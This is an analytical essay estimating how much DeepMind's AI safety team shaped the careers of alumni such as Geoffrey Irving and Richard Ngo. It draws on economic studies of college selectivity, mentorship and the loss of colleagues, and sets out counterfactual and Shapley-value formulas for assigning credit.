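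In 2026 Irving left the institute for family reasons, to return to California and start a nonprofit. Clark (2026) reported its launch in *Import AI 461* in mid-June, when it was called Sequent; it is now called Resolution. Its founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They hope to raise an initial $100–150 million and have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

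In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind. He had believed most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside an AI company, which has the newest models and the most computing power. He now calls this "a bad take" and says, in his least charitable reading, that he had his "AI lab blinders on". Some research, such as reinforcement learning at full scale, does go more smoothly inside a company. He thinks people there can easily conclude that this is the research that matters, and that groupthink makes them more likely to do so.

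An employer can therefore narrow a researcher's view as well as improve their skills, and an account of what DeepMind taught its staff should include both. DeepMind may not be solely responsible for Irving's narrow view, since he had also worked at OpenAI. He was about to found an independent organisation when he wrote the post, so he had a reason to stress the value of independent research. But he was describing his own mistake, after two years of working with researchers outside the companies, and people seldom invent such mistakes.

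### The people who worked with Irving

DeepMind could still deserve credit for what other people learned from Irving there. He is last, in the senior position, among the Sparrow paper's 34 authors. Amelia (Mia) Glaese, Nat McAleese, Maja Trebacz and John Aslanides are joint first authors. None of these four is on the roster, because the Sparrow paper wasn't among the documents used to compile it and the paper's author list doesn't show who was on Irving's team.

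Glaese and McAleese both worked on Gopher before they helped to lead Sparrow. They could learn from these two projects how a company builds a large language model and then how to train one on human judgements. Few employers could have taught both skills around 2021. It isn't clear how much experience they had when they joined DeepMind, and neither seems to have published an account of what they learned there.

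McAleese's later work suggests what a former colleague might take from Irving. By 2024 he was at OpenAI, working with Leike on models that help people find mistakes in code by criticising another system's work, much as a debater does. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that debate might one day help people judge a chatbot like Sparrow. McAleese may well have taken his interest in helping human judges from DeepMind to OpenAI. But Leike had been writing about AI assistants for such judges since 2018, so McAleese could also have acquired the interest from him after the move.

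Jonah Brown-Cohen, the first author of the 2023 debate paper, kept working with Irving after Irving left DeepMind. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites two further papers on debate by the pair and other co-authors. Their continued collaboration suggests that the job gave both men something more lasting than a shared project.

However, a good supervisor can teach people anywhere. Irving hired Barnes at OpenAI, and she later went to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI deserves the credit for that part of her training. If Irving had never moved, he would presumably have supervised more people there, and Sparrow's lead authors would have learned from somebody else or worked on something else. DeepMind supplied the models, the paid raters and the colleagues, but some of the benefit of Irving's supervision would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

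### Richard Ngo

Ngo has said more than any other junior member about what the team did for him. He told Manifold that he started reading about AI at school, partly on LessWrong. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's in machine learning at Cambridge. DeepMind hired him as a research engineer in 2018. He recalls that the company cared a lot about academic credentials at the time and wanted people to have PhDs, so he had less freedom to choose his own work than a research scientist such as Leike.

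Ngo worked with Leike on some of the early RLHF experiments in simulated worlds, which should have been valuable practice for his later job at OpenAI. But in *What just happened?* he writes that he was "very unproductive" in 2019, and he now thinks this was because he felt alienated from the work. People can learn very different amounts from the same project. Ngo gave up engineering, while Leike went on to lead RLHF research at OpenAI.

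Ngo told Manifold that after he joined DeepMind, he realised everyone was more confused about AGI than he had expected. He wanted to know what people meant by the term and what supported the arguments that AGI could threaten humanity's survival. He says he has been pursuing these questions more or less ever since.

Ngo decided to leave DeepMind before he had an offer from OpenAI. He left in 2020 and began a PhD at Cambridge in the philosophy of machine learning, which he says was barely a field. About a year later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contacted him on Facebook, and Ngo became the company's in-house futurist. He and Leike joined OpenAI in the same year, but Ngo had studied philosophy between the two jobs.

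His influence since then has come mostly from explaining the alignment problem. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he says that writing short, convincing explanations of it for people who understand machine learning had been "nobody's job for a while". He wrote a report, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, to fill part of that gap. He also designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course in which small groups meet weekly for a couple of months to discuss the main ideas. At the time of the interview, the course was on its third group of students and had a parallel programme on AI governance. Ngo was by then leading a team at OpenAI.

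If DeepMind helped cause this work, it did so largely by showing Ngo what was missing. He might have noticed the same confusion at any organisation that took AGI seriously, and he had been moving between philosophy and machine learning since he was an undergraduate. Still, at DeepMind he could see for himself how machine learning researchers thought about AGI, and this must have helped him write for them.

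Working at DeepMind probably helped Ngo's standing too. On Manifold, Hsu told Ngo he was inclined to trust him more than a pure philosopher because he had spent time doing machine learning. Ngo's master's degree would have earned him some of that trust, but his two years at DeepMind are harder to dismiss.

### Other junior researchers and interns

Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote the team's 2020 essay on specification gaming, and he and Jonathan Uesato are both authors of the Gopher paper. Uesato then worked on Sparrow, so he was at DeepMind in 2022, two years later than the roster shows. Both men had a chance to learn about large language models at DeepMind, whereas most of the safety team's earlier members had worked only with small agents. But more than 60 people worked on Gopher, and the author list doesn't show whether someone trained the model or wrote a few tests for it. There is no record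 of what Mikulik and Uesato did before DeepMind or what they think they learned there.

David Krueger is the one intern from the period whose earlier work is easy to trace. He and Leike had already written about rewards together in 2016, and the internship let them take the subject further. Krueger therefore knew both the problem and Leike before he arrived, though he may still have learned a good deal there.

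### Famous alumni and trainable ones

Irving's later career is much easier to follow than the junior researchers' careers. He has been chief scientist of a government institute and of a new nonprofit, and he discusses his past in long interviews. Someone who asks what DeepMind's alumni achieved will hear about him first, though DeepMind probably contributed less to his career than to most of theirs. The junior researchers, who had the most to learn, appear mainly in long author lists. Ngo is an exception because he writes and speaks so much about himself, and he describes finding good questions more than acquiring skills.

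A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose Irving's work after DeepMind is worth 100 units, and his time there accounts for 5% of that. Suppose also that ten junior researchers each go on to do work worth 10 units, and DeepMind accounts for 30% of it. DeepMind would then have added 5 units through Irving and 30 through the junior researchers, although their combined work is worth the same as his. Nobody knows the real percentages, but a judgement based on the famous cases could credit DeepMind with careers it did little to shape or miss the people it helped most.

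Irving's plans for Resolution show why it's useful for some teams to take beginners. He and his fellow founders write in their launch post that it takes long experience and intensive mentorship to learn which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They don't currently plan to hire people who still need much of that mentorship, and they worry that this could reduce the opportunities for younger researchers. Ngo, who had just finished a master's degree in 2018, might not have been hired there.

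## How have other studies separated training from selection?

A list of DeepMind's successful alumni would look much the same whether the team had trained them well or only hired well. A longer list wouldn't help, since DeepMind both chose and employed everyone on it. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done without the job. Economists who study universities face the same problem, so they look for similar people who ended up in different places for reasons that had little to do with their ability.

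### Students who had the same offers

Americans who went to selective colleges earn more than those who went to less selective ones. Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, asked how much of this difference the colleges cause. They compared the 1995 earnings of people who had entered 30 colleges in 1976. Among the 14,238 who worked full time, people earned about 7.6% more if their college's average score on the SAT, an admissions test, was 100 points higher. This estimate adjusts for each person's own test score, family income and several other characteristics.

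But admissions officers know more about applicants than researchers do. Suppose that earnings follow the equation

log earnings = a + b × S + c × X + d × U + luck.

S is the average SAT score at the college, X is what researchers can measure about the student, and U is what only the admissions officers saw, such as motivation that came across in an essay. b is the effect of the college. Selective colleges tend to admit students with high U, so if researchers leave U out, their estimate of b includes some of the effect of motivation.

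A student's acceptances and rejections are evidence about U. If one college admits a student and a slightly more selective one doesn't, the student probably falls between the two colleges' standards. Dale and Krueger therefore grouped people who had received the same decisions from equally selective colleges, and compared those who then chose differently. They could match 6,335 people. Within these groups, the advantage of a more selective college disappeared. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data ruled out a gain of more than about 3% per 100 points.

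Dale and Krueger (2011), in *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career*, found much the same using government earnings records and a later group of students. But Black and Hispanic students, and students whose parents had less education, still seemed to gain a good deal from a selective college.

The main weakness is that students don't choose among their offers at random. Students with higher test scores were more likely to choose the most selective college that admitted them. If students with more of the unmeasured qualities did so too, the estimates are too high. Students may also have picked the college that suited them best, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

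The result also covers only people who went to college. Which college they attended still predicted their earnings, and people from colleges with higher tuition earned more even after the correction, perhaps because those colleges spent more on teaching. A famous name can therefore have a different effect from good resources.

The equivalent for DeepMind would be people who had an offer from the safety team but took another job. Dale and Krueger suggest that employers' hiring decisions could be used in the same way as college admissions. DeepMind may still have the names of those who declined, and a researcher could find some of them by asking at other laboratories. But the roster has 20 people, so if two thirds of those with offers accepted, only about 10 declined. Dale and Krueger judged a second sample of 2,127 workers to be too small for matching.

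People who turned DeepMind down probably had good alternatives, such as OpenAI or a university group. Comparing them with the people who joined would show whether DeepMind trained researchers better than those alternatives did, but it would reveal little about DeepMind's effect on people who would have left the field without the job.

Rejected applicants are probably more numerous, but they were presumably weaker on average than the people DeepMind hired, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect of training. If, despite this bias, people who narrowly missed a job on the team did nearly as well as those who got one, the team probably added little to what its members could have learned elsewhere.

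### The sudden loss of a colleague

If a scientist publishes less after parting from a famous collaborator, the collaborator may have left because the work was already going badly. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying the sudden deaths of 112 leading American life scientists who were still active in research. They excluded another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have foreseen.

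They then followed 5,267 of the scientists' coauthors at American medical schools. They matched nearly all of them to a similar researcher whose own eminent coauthor was still alive and whose output had followed the same trend before the death. Afterward, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, giving more weight to papers in more-cited journals. Excluding papers written with the dead scientist, the fall was about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and there was no sign of recovery.

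Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether the coauthors had lost ideas or connections, which is close to the difference between quality and standing. If connections had mattered most, coauthors of scientists with ties to grant committees should have suffered more, but they didn't. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics did suffer more, and working at the same institution made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, though they couldn't rule out some other kinds of influence, such as help with journal editors.

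The study's main weakness as evidence about training is that it covers established academics, many of whom ran their own laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues say they measured the influence of peers, not the effects of mentoring. About 8% of the coauthors had trained under the scientist who died, and the estimate for this group was too imprecise to show whether they lost more or less than the others.

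Losing a leading scientist may hurt their coauthors without hurting the field as a whole. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a leading scientist died, researchers who had never worked with them published markedly more in the same field.

The nearest equivalents at DeepMind are Leike's departure in 2021 and Irving's in 2023. A researcher could use public author lists to count their colleagues' publications before and after each departure. But both men chose when to leave, and Irving kept writing papers with Brown-Cohen.

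An effect of this size would also be too small to detect. Ten colleagues who each publish three papers a year would publish 90 over three years, and an 8% fall would reduce that to about 83. Chance alone would typically make two such totals differ by about 10.

### Professors dismissed by the Nazi government

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, which employed most university professors. By the end of 1934, 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Students already working on their doctorates had not chosen their universities with the dismissals in mind, so the sudden change in who taught them had little to do with their own ability.

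In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' work. He then estimated how changes in quality caused by the dismissals affected students' careers, allowing for lasting differences between departments and for changes that affected all students in a given year.

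The last column of the table gives the effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differed:

| Outcome | All students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations as a mathematician | 30% | +16 percentage points |
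| Lifetime citations | 11 on average | +6.3 |

These are large effects, and they are the best evidence here that good teachers can change a research career. The main weakness is that the dismissals disrupted students' training as well as lowering the quality of teaching. Some students lost a supervisor halfway through a thesis, and with them someone who might have recommended them for jobs, which is different from never having had a good supervisor. In some departments the dismissed professors had been cited less than their colleagues, so average quality rose. This helps to separate quality from disruption, but probably not completely.

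In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger used the same dismissals to study the scientists who stayed in Germany. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department reduced their output, even when the colleagues were outstanding. But losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to the paper's 2009 working version. In another version, Waldinger explains that the local department matters more to young researchers, who do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university.

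DeepMind's recruits fell between the students and the professors, since several already had doctorates and contacts but were new to deep reinforcement learning. If Waldinger's results apply to them, sitting near famous professors may have helped Leike less than working with Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI did.

To repeat Waldinger's design, a researcher would need an event that kept people off the team, or took away their supervisors, for reasons unrelated to their ability. People who accepted an offer but then couldn't get a visa, or lost the job to a hiring freeze, would make an excellent comparison. DeepMind would know whether there were any, but there can't have been many. Waldinger had 33 departments to compare, and far fewer organisations had a technical AI safety team between 2016 and 2022.

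### Students of comparable mentors

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of who had supervised whom among nearly 40,000 scientists. It compared students whose mentors later won scientific prizes with matched students whose mentors did not. Students can't have chosen their mentors because of these prizes, since the mentors had not yet won them. The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to become leading scientists. Uzzi told Chemistry World that this meant election to the US National Academy of Sciences, a place among the most cited 25% in the field, or a prize of their own.

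The main weakness of this design is that matching can only cover what the databases record. The future prizewinners may have picked more promising students, or the best students may have recognised unusually good mentors. A student's discoveries may also have helped the mentor win the prize. Any of these would make the mentors look like better teachers than they were.

Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. This is a reason not to judge a training effect by how closely someone's later work resembles the old team's. Leike, for example, may have used skills he learned at DeepMind in newer research such as his work on weak-to-strong generalisation.

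There is some evidence that training still matters after the doctorate, which was when DeepMind hired Leike, Krakovna and Shah. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, who had both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. The postdoctoral mentors contributed more to the researchers' success than the doctoral mentors did. But postdoctoral mentors choose people who already have a doctoral record, so selection could also explain some of the difference.

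This design needs less help from DeepMind than any of the others. A researcher could pair each person on the roster with someone who had a similar publication record, doctoral subject and interest in safety in the same year, but who went to OpenAI, CHAI or a university. Public CVs and papers would supply most of the data. Matching the mentors would be harder, because companies don't publish records of who supervised whom, so the researcher would have to ask the alumni.

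### Asking the researchers themselves

A survey could ask alumni what influenced their careers and what they would have done without the team. No such survey of DeepMind's safety team seems to have been published, though several members have answered similar questions in interviews and essays.

People may give an employer too much credit because they are grateful, because the job makes a neat turning point in their story, or because they have forgotten their other options. They may also give it too little, because habits they picked up from colleagues can come to feel like their own and most people like to think they would have succeeded anyway. Ngo's later disapproval of safety research at AI companies could also affect his memory of what he learned at DeepMind.

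The date of the survey matters too. Irving did not decide that he had worn "AI lab blinders" until after he had left for government. If asked in December 2023 how DeepMind had affected his judgement, he would probably have given a more favourable answer.

People can misremember even facts after enough time. The people in Dale and Krueger's main sample were recalling college applications from about 20 years earlier. Dale and Krueger worried that high earners might be more likely to remember applying to elite colleges, which would make the colleges' effect look smaller than it was. They checked their results against a second survey, which had asked students about their applications within about a year of leaving school.

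An AI company could do something similar by asking recruits in their first week which other offers they had and what they would have done if the company had turned them down. It is too late to do this with people who joined DeepMind between 2016 and 2022, but they could check their old emails, which would be more reliable than their memories.

### How many people would a study need?

Suppose that 15% of comparable researchers go on to lead an alignment team, and that working at DeepMind doubles the chance to 30%, which would be a very large training effect. We would expect six leaders among 20 recruits and three among 20 matched outsiders. But if the job made no difference and everyone had a 22.5% chance, a gap of three or more in either direction would still appear about a third of the time.

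A study with an 80% chance of detecting the doubling would need about 120 people in each group, six times as many as are on the roster. Researchers might reach that number by adding the early members of other safety teams, but they would then be measuring the average effect of such teams rather than the effect of DeepMind's team. They could also include everyone who has joined DeepMind's team since 2022, but those recruits joined a larger team in a much better-known field, so their experience may not show what the job did for someone in 2016.

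With so few people, evidence about one person's alternatives can be more useful than an average. If we found that Leike had an offer from OpenAI in 2016, we would learn more about what he would have done without DeepMind than we could from comparing 40 careers.

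## What would these researchers have done without DeepMind's safety team?

Nobody has published a list of the job offers that the team's recruits turned down, but we can narrow down their options by looking at which other organisations employed AI safety researchers when each recruit joined, and whether those organisations could have hired more. A handful of tiny groups offered such jobs in 2016, and by 2021 there were several well-funded employers.

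### No safety team, or no DeepMind

The answer also depends on whether we imagine DeepMind without a safety team or no DeepMind at all. In the first case, the recruits could have gone to OpenAI, or joined another part of DeepMind and worked on safety when they had time. If Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had never founded DeepMind, OpenAI might not have existed either.

OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to DeepMind. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or lose to it. Tom's Hardware concludes that DeepMind's success was probably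 a major reason OpenAI was founded.

But Altman's email was about Google, which had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain. Musk told OpenAI's Greg Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that the company came out of a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page had reportedly called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026) for putting humanity's survival above that of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Michigan Public (2026), covering the same testimony, describes Google as leading in AI at the time with DeepMind, so Musk's fear of Google is hard to separate from his fear of DeepMind.

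Musk isn't a neutral witness. He also testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, according to The Decoder, but in the published emails Altman is the first to suggest a project. Without DeepMind, somebody would probably still have set up a rival to Google, though perhaps later and with less money.

To judge the safety team, it is better to imagine a world in which DeepMind and OpenAI both exist but the team does not. Legg could easily have helped found DeepMind without starting the team. If we removed DeepMind too, we would learn about the influence of a large company, including on everything OpenAI later did, but much less about the influence of a couple of dozen safety researchers.

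### Other jobs in 2016 and 2017

The best estimates of how many people worked on technical AI safety at the end of 2016 come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017):

| Organisation | Technical safety researchers |
|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 7 research fellows |
| DeepMind | 3 to 4, most of whom had just joined |
| OpenAI and Google Brain | probably 0.5 to 1.5 |

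The company figures are full-time equivalents, and the DeepMind figure is based on anecdotes about hiring. There are no comparable figures for the Future of Humanity Institute, which did only limited technical work, or for CHAI, which opened that year.

According to AI Impacts, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but together they spent only about $6.6 million, an average of about $130,000. Many of these programmes must therefore have been a single researcher or a professor with a grant. Many of the university projects depended on grants from the Future of Life Institute, which were due to end in 2018, as were the grants supporting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher who stayed in Oxford or took a university post might have had to find new funding within two years, while DeepMind could pay its researchers from its own budget.

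OpenAI was the closest substitute for DeepMind. In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin (2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*) that OpenAI's safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. The company had about 55 employees. Amodei said that OpenAI and DeepMind had very similar research agendas, and that their focus on reinforcement learning set them apart from other institutions.

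OpenAI had its own training environments. Amodei had hoped to use one of them, Universe, for safety research, by training an agent on one online racing game and watching how it misbehaved in another. But Universe was hard to combine with machine learning, and by 2017 OpenAI was moving away from it. Many of Amodei's colleagues also doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet. A safety researcher at OpenAI would have had some of the same frustrations as one at DeepMind, and probably fewer engineers to help.

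It is less clear how many people OpenAI would have hired. Amodei told Wiblin that the company was actively looking for safety researchers but wanted to stay small and hire only its top choices. Hiring Krakovna, Leike and Ortega would have roughly quadrupled its safety staff at the end of 2016. Distance was probably not the main obstacle, since OpenAI's first offer letters came with help getting a visa. Leike probably had the best chance of the three, given how soon he was working with Amodei and Christiano.

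The others had good options too. Krakovna could have stayed closer to the Future of Life Institute, which was paying for technical research at universities. Orseau and Everitt would have fitted in at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose mathematical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. All of them would probably have kept working on AI safety, but Orseau and Everitt would have had much less reason to learn to train neural networks.

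Google Brain was another possibility. Chris Olah and Dan Mané, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked at Google. Google Brain also ran a residency, which Leike recommended to Wiblin and Harris as an alternative to a PhD. Someone who mainly needed to learn machine learning could have learned it there, though with fewer colleagues who cared about AGI safety.

### Other jobs from 2018 to 2022

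For later years, there are lists of employers but hardly any headcounts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists nine technical groups that existed by 2016, including DeepMind, and only three more that started between 2017 and 2020. Its dates are rough. For example, it puts the start of David Krueger's Cambridge research group in 2016, two years before his internship at DeepMind. Still, the number of employers seems to have grown slowly in these years.

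AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, gives a more encouraging picture. It records 627 positions that began in 2016 and 931 in 2021. But its definition of "position" is loose. It lists Bostrom under seven organisations, including DeepMind, and Christiano under ten. The figures suggest that the field was growing, but they don't show how many full-time research jobs a newcomer could have applied for.

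Ngo had only a master's degree in 2018, so he probably had fewer options than the people with doctorates, but he could have started his PhD straight away. He was interested in AI before he took the job and stayed interested after he left, so he would probably have ended up in the field without the team, though perhaps as more of a philosopher.

Shah had far more choice when he joined in late 2020. While he was a fifth-year PhD student, the Future of Life Institute had interviewed him about how CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and other organisations approached alignment. He probably knew the possible employers as well as almost anyone, and many of them knew him through his newsletter. Irving already had a job at OpenAI and could have stayed there.

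Anyone who joined DeepMind's team in 2021 or 2022 could also have applied to Anthropic or the Alignment Research Center, so, all else being equal, the team deserves less credit for keeping a late recruit in the field than an early one. We don't know enough about the late recruits to say whether they differed from the early ones in other relevant ways.

### Were people or jobs scarce?

In 2018 Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the shortage of talent in technical AI safety was much larger than the shortage of money. Too few people had the right background and were also excited about the problem.

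Suppose three qualified people want safety jobs, and DeepMind and OpenAI have four vacancies each. If DeepMind's vacancies disappear, all three people can work at OpenAI and the field loses nobody. If OpenAI had only one vacancy, the field would lose two people. Leike's remark suggests that the field was closer to the case with plenty of vacancies, at least for people with machine learning PhDs. An employer adds little by merely hiring such people, because another employer would have hired them. It adds more if it brings new people into the field or makes existing researchers better at their work.

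But the shortage was of people with both machine learning expertise and an interest in safety. A specialist without that interest had plenty of other work. Leike said that many companies wanted to "throw money at" people with a machine learning PhD. Brockman's emails from February 2016 mention a researcher earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and another earning $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock. Any such specialist whom the safety team persuaded to work on alignment would probably otherwise have taken a well-paid job on something else.

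People who cared about safety but lacked a machine learning background didn't have the skills that employers were short of, and Leike warned that people who tried independent safety research early on tended not to succeed. If Ngo is right that DeepMind's team mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds, it gave jobs to some people who might have struggled to get hired at OpenAI. They could have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or back to a university, but would have had less chance to learn from experiments with deep learning.

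Leike was recruiting when he said this, and he ended the interview by inviting listeners to apply, so he had a reason to stress how much the field needed them. Amodei's account of OpenAI's small team and vacancies also suggests that the field needed people, but he was recruiting too.

### Whom did DeepMind draw away from other groups?

AI Impacts reported in early 2017 that several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. It didn't name them, but Leike and Krakovna fit the description. It assumed that each company researcher cost about $300,000 a year, including computing, and warned that spending on safety had therefore risen faster than the amount of research. In a footnote it added, without giving evidence, that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable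 at DeepMind than elsewhere.

Counterfactual credit already subtracts the work a recruit would have done in the old job, so counting that lost work as a separate cost would subtract it twice. The remaining cost falls on other people, such as colleagues who lose a collaborator or students who lose a supervisor.

A recruit's old employer can sometimes hire a replacement. If the replacement would otherwise have worked outside the field, DeepMind's hire has indirectly created a job for a newcomer. But the severe shortage of qualified people that gave recruits other options also made it harder for their former groups to replace them. Oxford only partly lost Leike, who was still a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018.

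Leike told Wiblin and Harris that universities had lost so many senior machine learning researchers to industry that few professors were left to train students, and competition for PhD places had become extremely fierce. DeepMind had hired some of these professors, but mostly for ordinary AI research. It would have hired them without a safety team, so their departure from academia shouldn't count against the team.

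DeepMind and OpenAI also competed for staff directly. On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. The next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. These employees were general AI researchers, and no similar competition for safety researchers is on record.

### A formula for counterfactual credit

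Let p be the chance that a recruit goes on to do alignment research, and q the value of that research if they do. The subscript 1 means with the team and 0 means without it. If we ignore the value of anything they do outside alignment, then

credit = p₁q₁ − p₀q₀ = (p₁ − p₀)q₀ + p₁(q₁ − q₀).

The term (p₁ − p₀)q₀ is the credit for entry into the field. The term p₁(q₁ − q₀) is the credit for quality, which includes better standing if that lets someone do more valuable work. Gross credit is p₁q₁.

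The inputs below are invented. The committed researcher would almost certainly have worked on alignment anyway, and the newcomer probably wouldn't have.

| | p₁ | p₀ | q₁ | q₀ | Gross credit | Credit for entry | Credit for quality | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed researcher | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Newcomer | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.315 | 0.18 | 0.495 |

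The team deserves 21% of the gross credit for the committed researcher's later work and about 83% for the newcomer's. So although the committed researcher's work is worth nearly twice as much, the team gets only half as much counterfactual credit for it as for the newcomer's.

We can see which assumptions matter by changing one input at a time and leaving the others as they were:

| Input changed | Committed researcher: range tried | Resulting credit | Newcomer: range tried | Resulting credit |
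|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.195 to 0.795 |
| p₀ | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.34 to 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.565 to 0.25 |
| q₁ | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.05 to 0.43 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.315 to 0.675 |
| q₀ | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.42 to −0.03 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.525 to 0.45 |

For the committed researcher, the team's credit depends almost entirely on how good their research would have been elsewhere. If q₀, the quality of that research, is 1.3, the credit is slightly negative, because they would have done better without the team. This is plausible, since Leike, for example, might have learned to train language models years earlier at OpenAI.

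For a newcomer, p₁, the probability of doing alignment research after joining the team, matters most. We can check it by counting how many such recruits still do alignment research. Nobody can observe p₀, the probability that they would have done this research without the team, and raising it from 0.15 to 0.50 halves the team's credit. Anyone who claims that DeepMind brought a particular person into the field should therefore say what that person was about to do instead.

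The team's share of the credit also depends on how many recruits were already committed to safety. Between 6 and 19 of the 20 people on the roster had already worked on safety or something close to it; the range is wide because the histories of 13 are unknown. If we count those with prior work as committed researchers and the rest as newcomers, and keep the original inputs, the team deserves about 23% of the gross credit with 19 committed researchers and about 55% with 6. We might therefore learn more from finding out what those 13 people did before DeepMind than from interviewing Leike or Irving again.

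### When credits overlap

DeepMind is rarely the only institution that contributed to a researcher's success. Suppose someone learns about safety during a doctorate and then joins DeepMind. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that their later work would be worth 60 units with the doctorate alone, 20 with DeepMind alone, 100 with both and 0 with neither.

Without DeepMind, the value falls from 100 to 60, so DeepMind's counterfactual credit is 40. Without the doctorate, it falls from 100 to 20, so the university's credit is 80. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 120 because each includes the same 20 units, which the two kinds of training produce only in combination.

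The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the total without counting anything twice. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, works out what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | University adds | DeepMind adds |
|---|---|---|
| University first | 60 | 40 |
| DeepMind first | 80 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 70 | 30 |

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for using these values to divide credit when several people or organisations contribute to something. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each can claim counterfactual credit for all 15 units, because the project needed both of them. If each wants as much counterfactual credit as possible, they will therefore choose the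 joint project, although the separate ones would produce 20 units in total. Sempere credits the example to a user called rohinmshah, presumably Rohin Shah.

Counterfactual credits can also add up to less than the value produced. Sempere points out that if Newton hadn't invented calculus, Leibniz still would have, and vice versa, so neither gets any counterfactual credit. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

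Something similar can happen with employers. Suppose one researcher would produce 100 units of work at either DeepMind or OpenAI, and nothing without a job at one of them. Each employer's counterfactual credit is zero, because the other would have hired the researcher. The Shapley shares are about 67 for the researcher and 17 for each employer. If instead there is one job and several equally good applicants with nothing else to do, the employer gets most of the credit. Sempere calculates that the employer gets 75 of the 100 units if there are three such applicants, and 50 if there is only one. If Leike was right about the shortage of qualified people, DeepMind's share should be towards the lower end.

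The shares depend on what we count as a separate contributor, though. Suppose the 60 units of earlier training come from a doctorate and a fellowship, and neither is worth anything without the other. Counting them separately lowers DeepMind's Shapley share from 30 to about 27, although nothing about DeepMind has changed and its counterfactual credit is still 40.

Counterfactual credit is the right measure for someone deciding whether to start or close a safety team. The philosopher William MacAskill defends this measure in a passage quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. In the example with the doctorate, closing the team would lose 40 units, but a director who relied on the Shapley share would expect to lose only 30. The Shapley share is more useful for dividing praise between DeepMind, Hutter's group, Oxford and Berkeley after the work is done,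 because the shares can't add up to more than the researchers achieved.

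## Did the alumni's later work make AI safer?

Richard Ngo, himself an alumnus, thinks much of the DeepMind alumni's research sped up the AI development that worried them. People who admire the alumni usually assume that their research did at least some good, but the value of a person's research, q in the formula for counterfactual credit, can be negative. If the team's training made someone's research more harmful, the team deserves blame for the added harm. Suppose a researcher would have worked on alignment with or without the team, and the research is worth −1.2 with the team's training and −1 without it. The team's credit is then −0.2.

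### Ngo's argument

Many alignment researchers planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic they ended up doing a great deal for capabilities:

1. Around 2018 Christiano, Irving and Leike each had a proposal for scalable oversight. They justified working on RLHF as a first step towards it.
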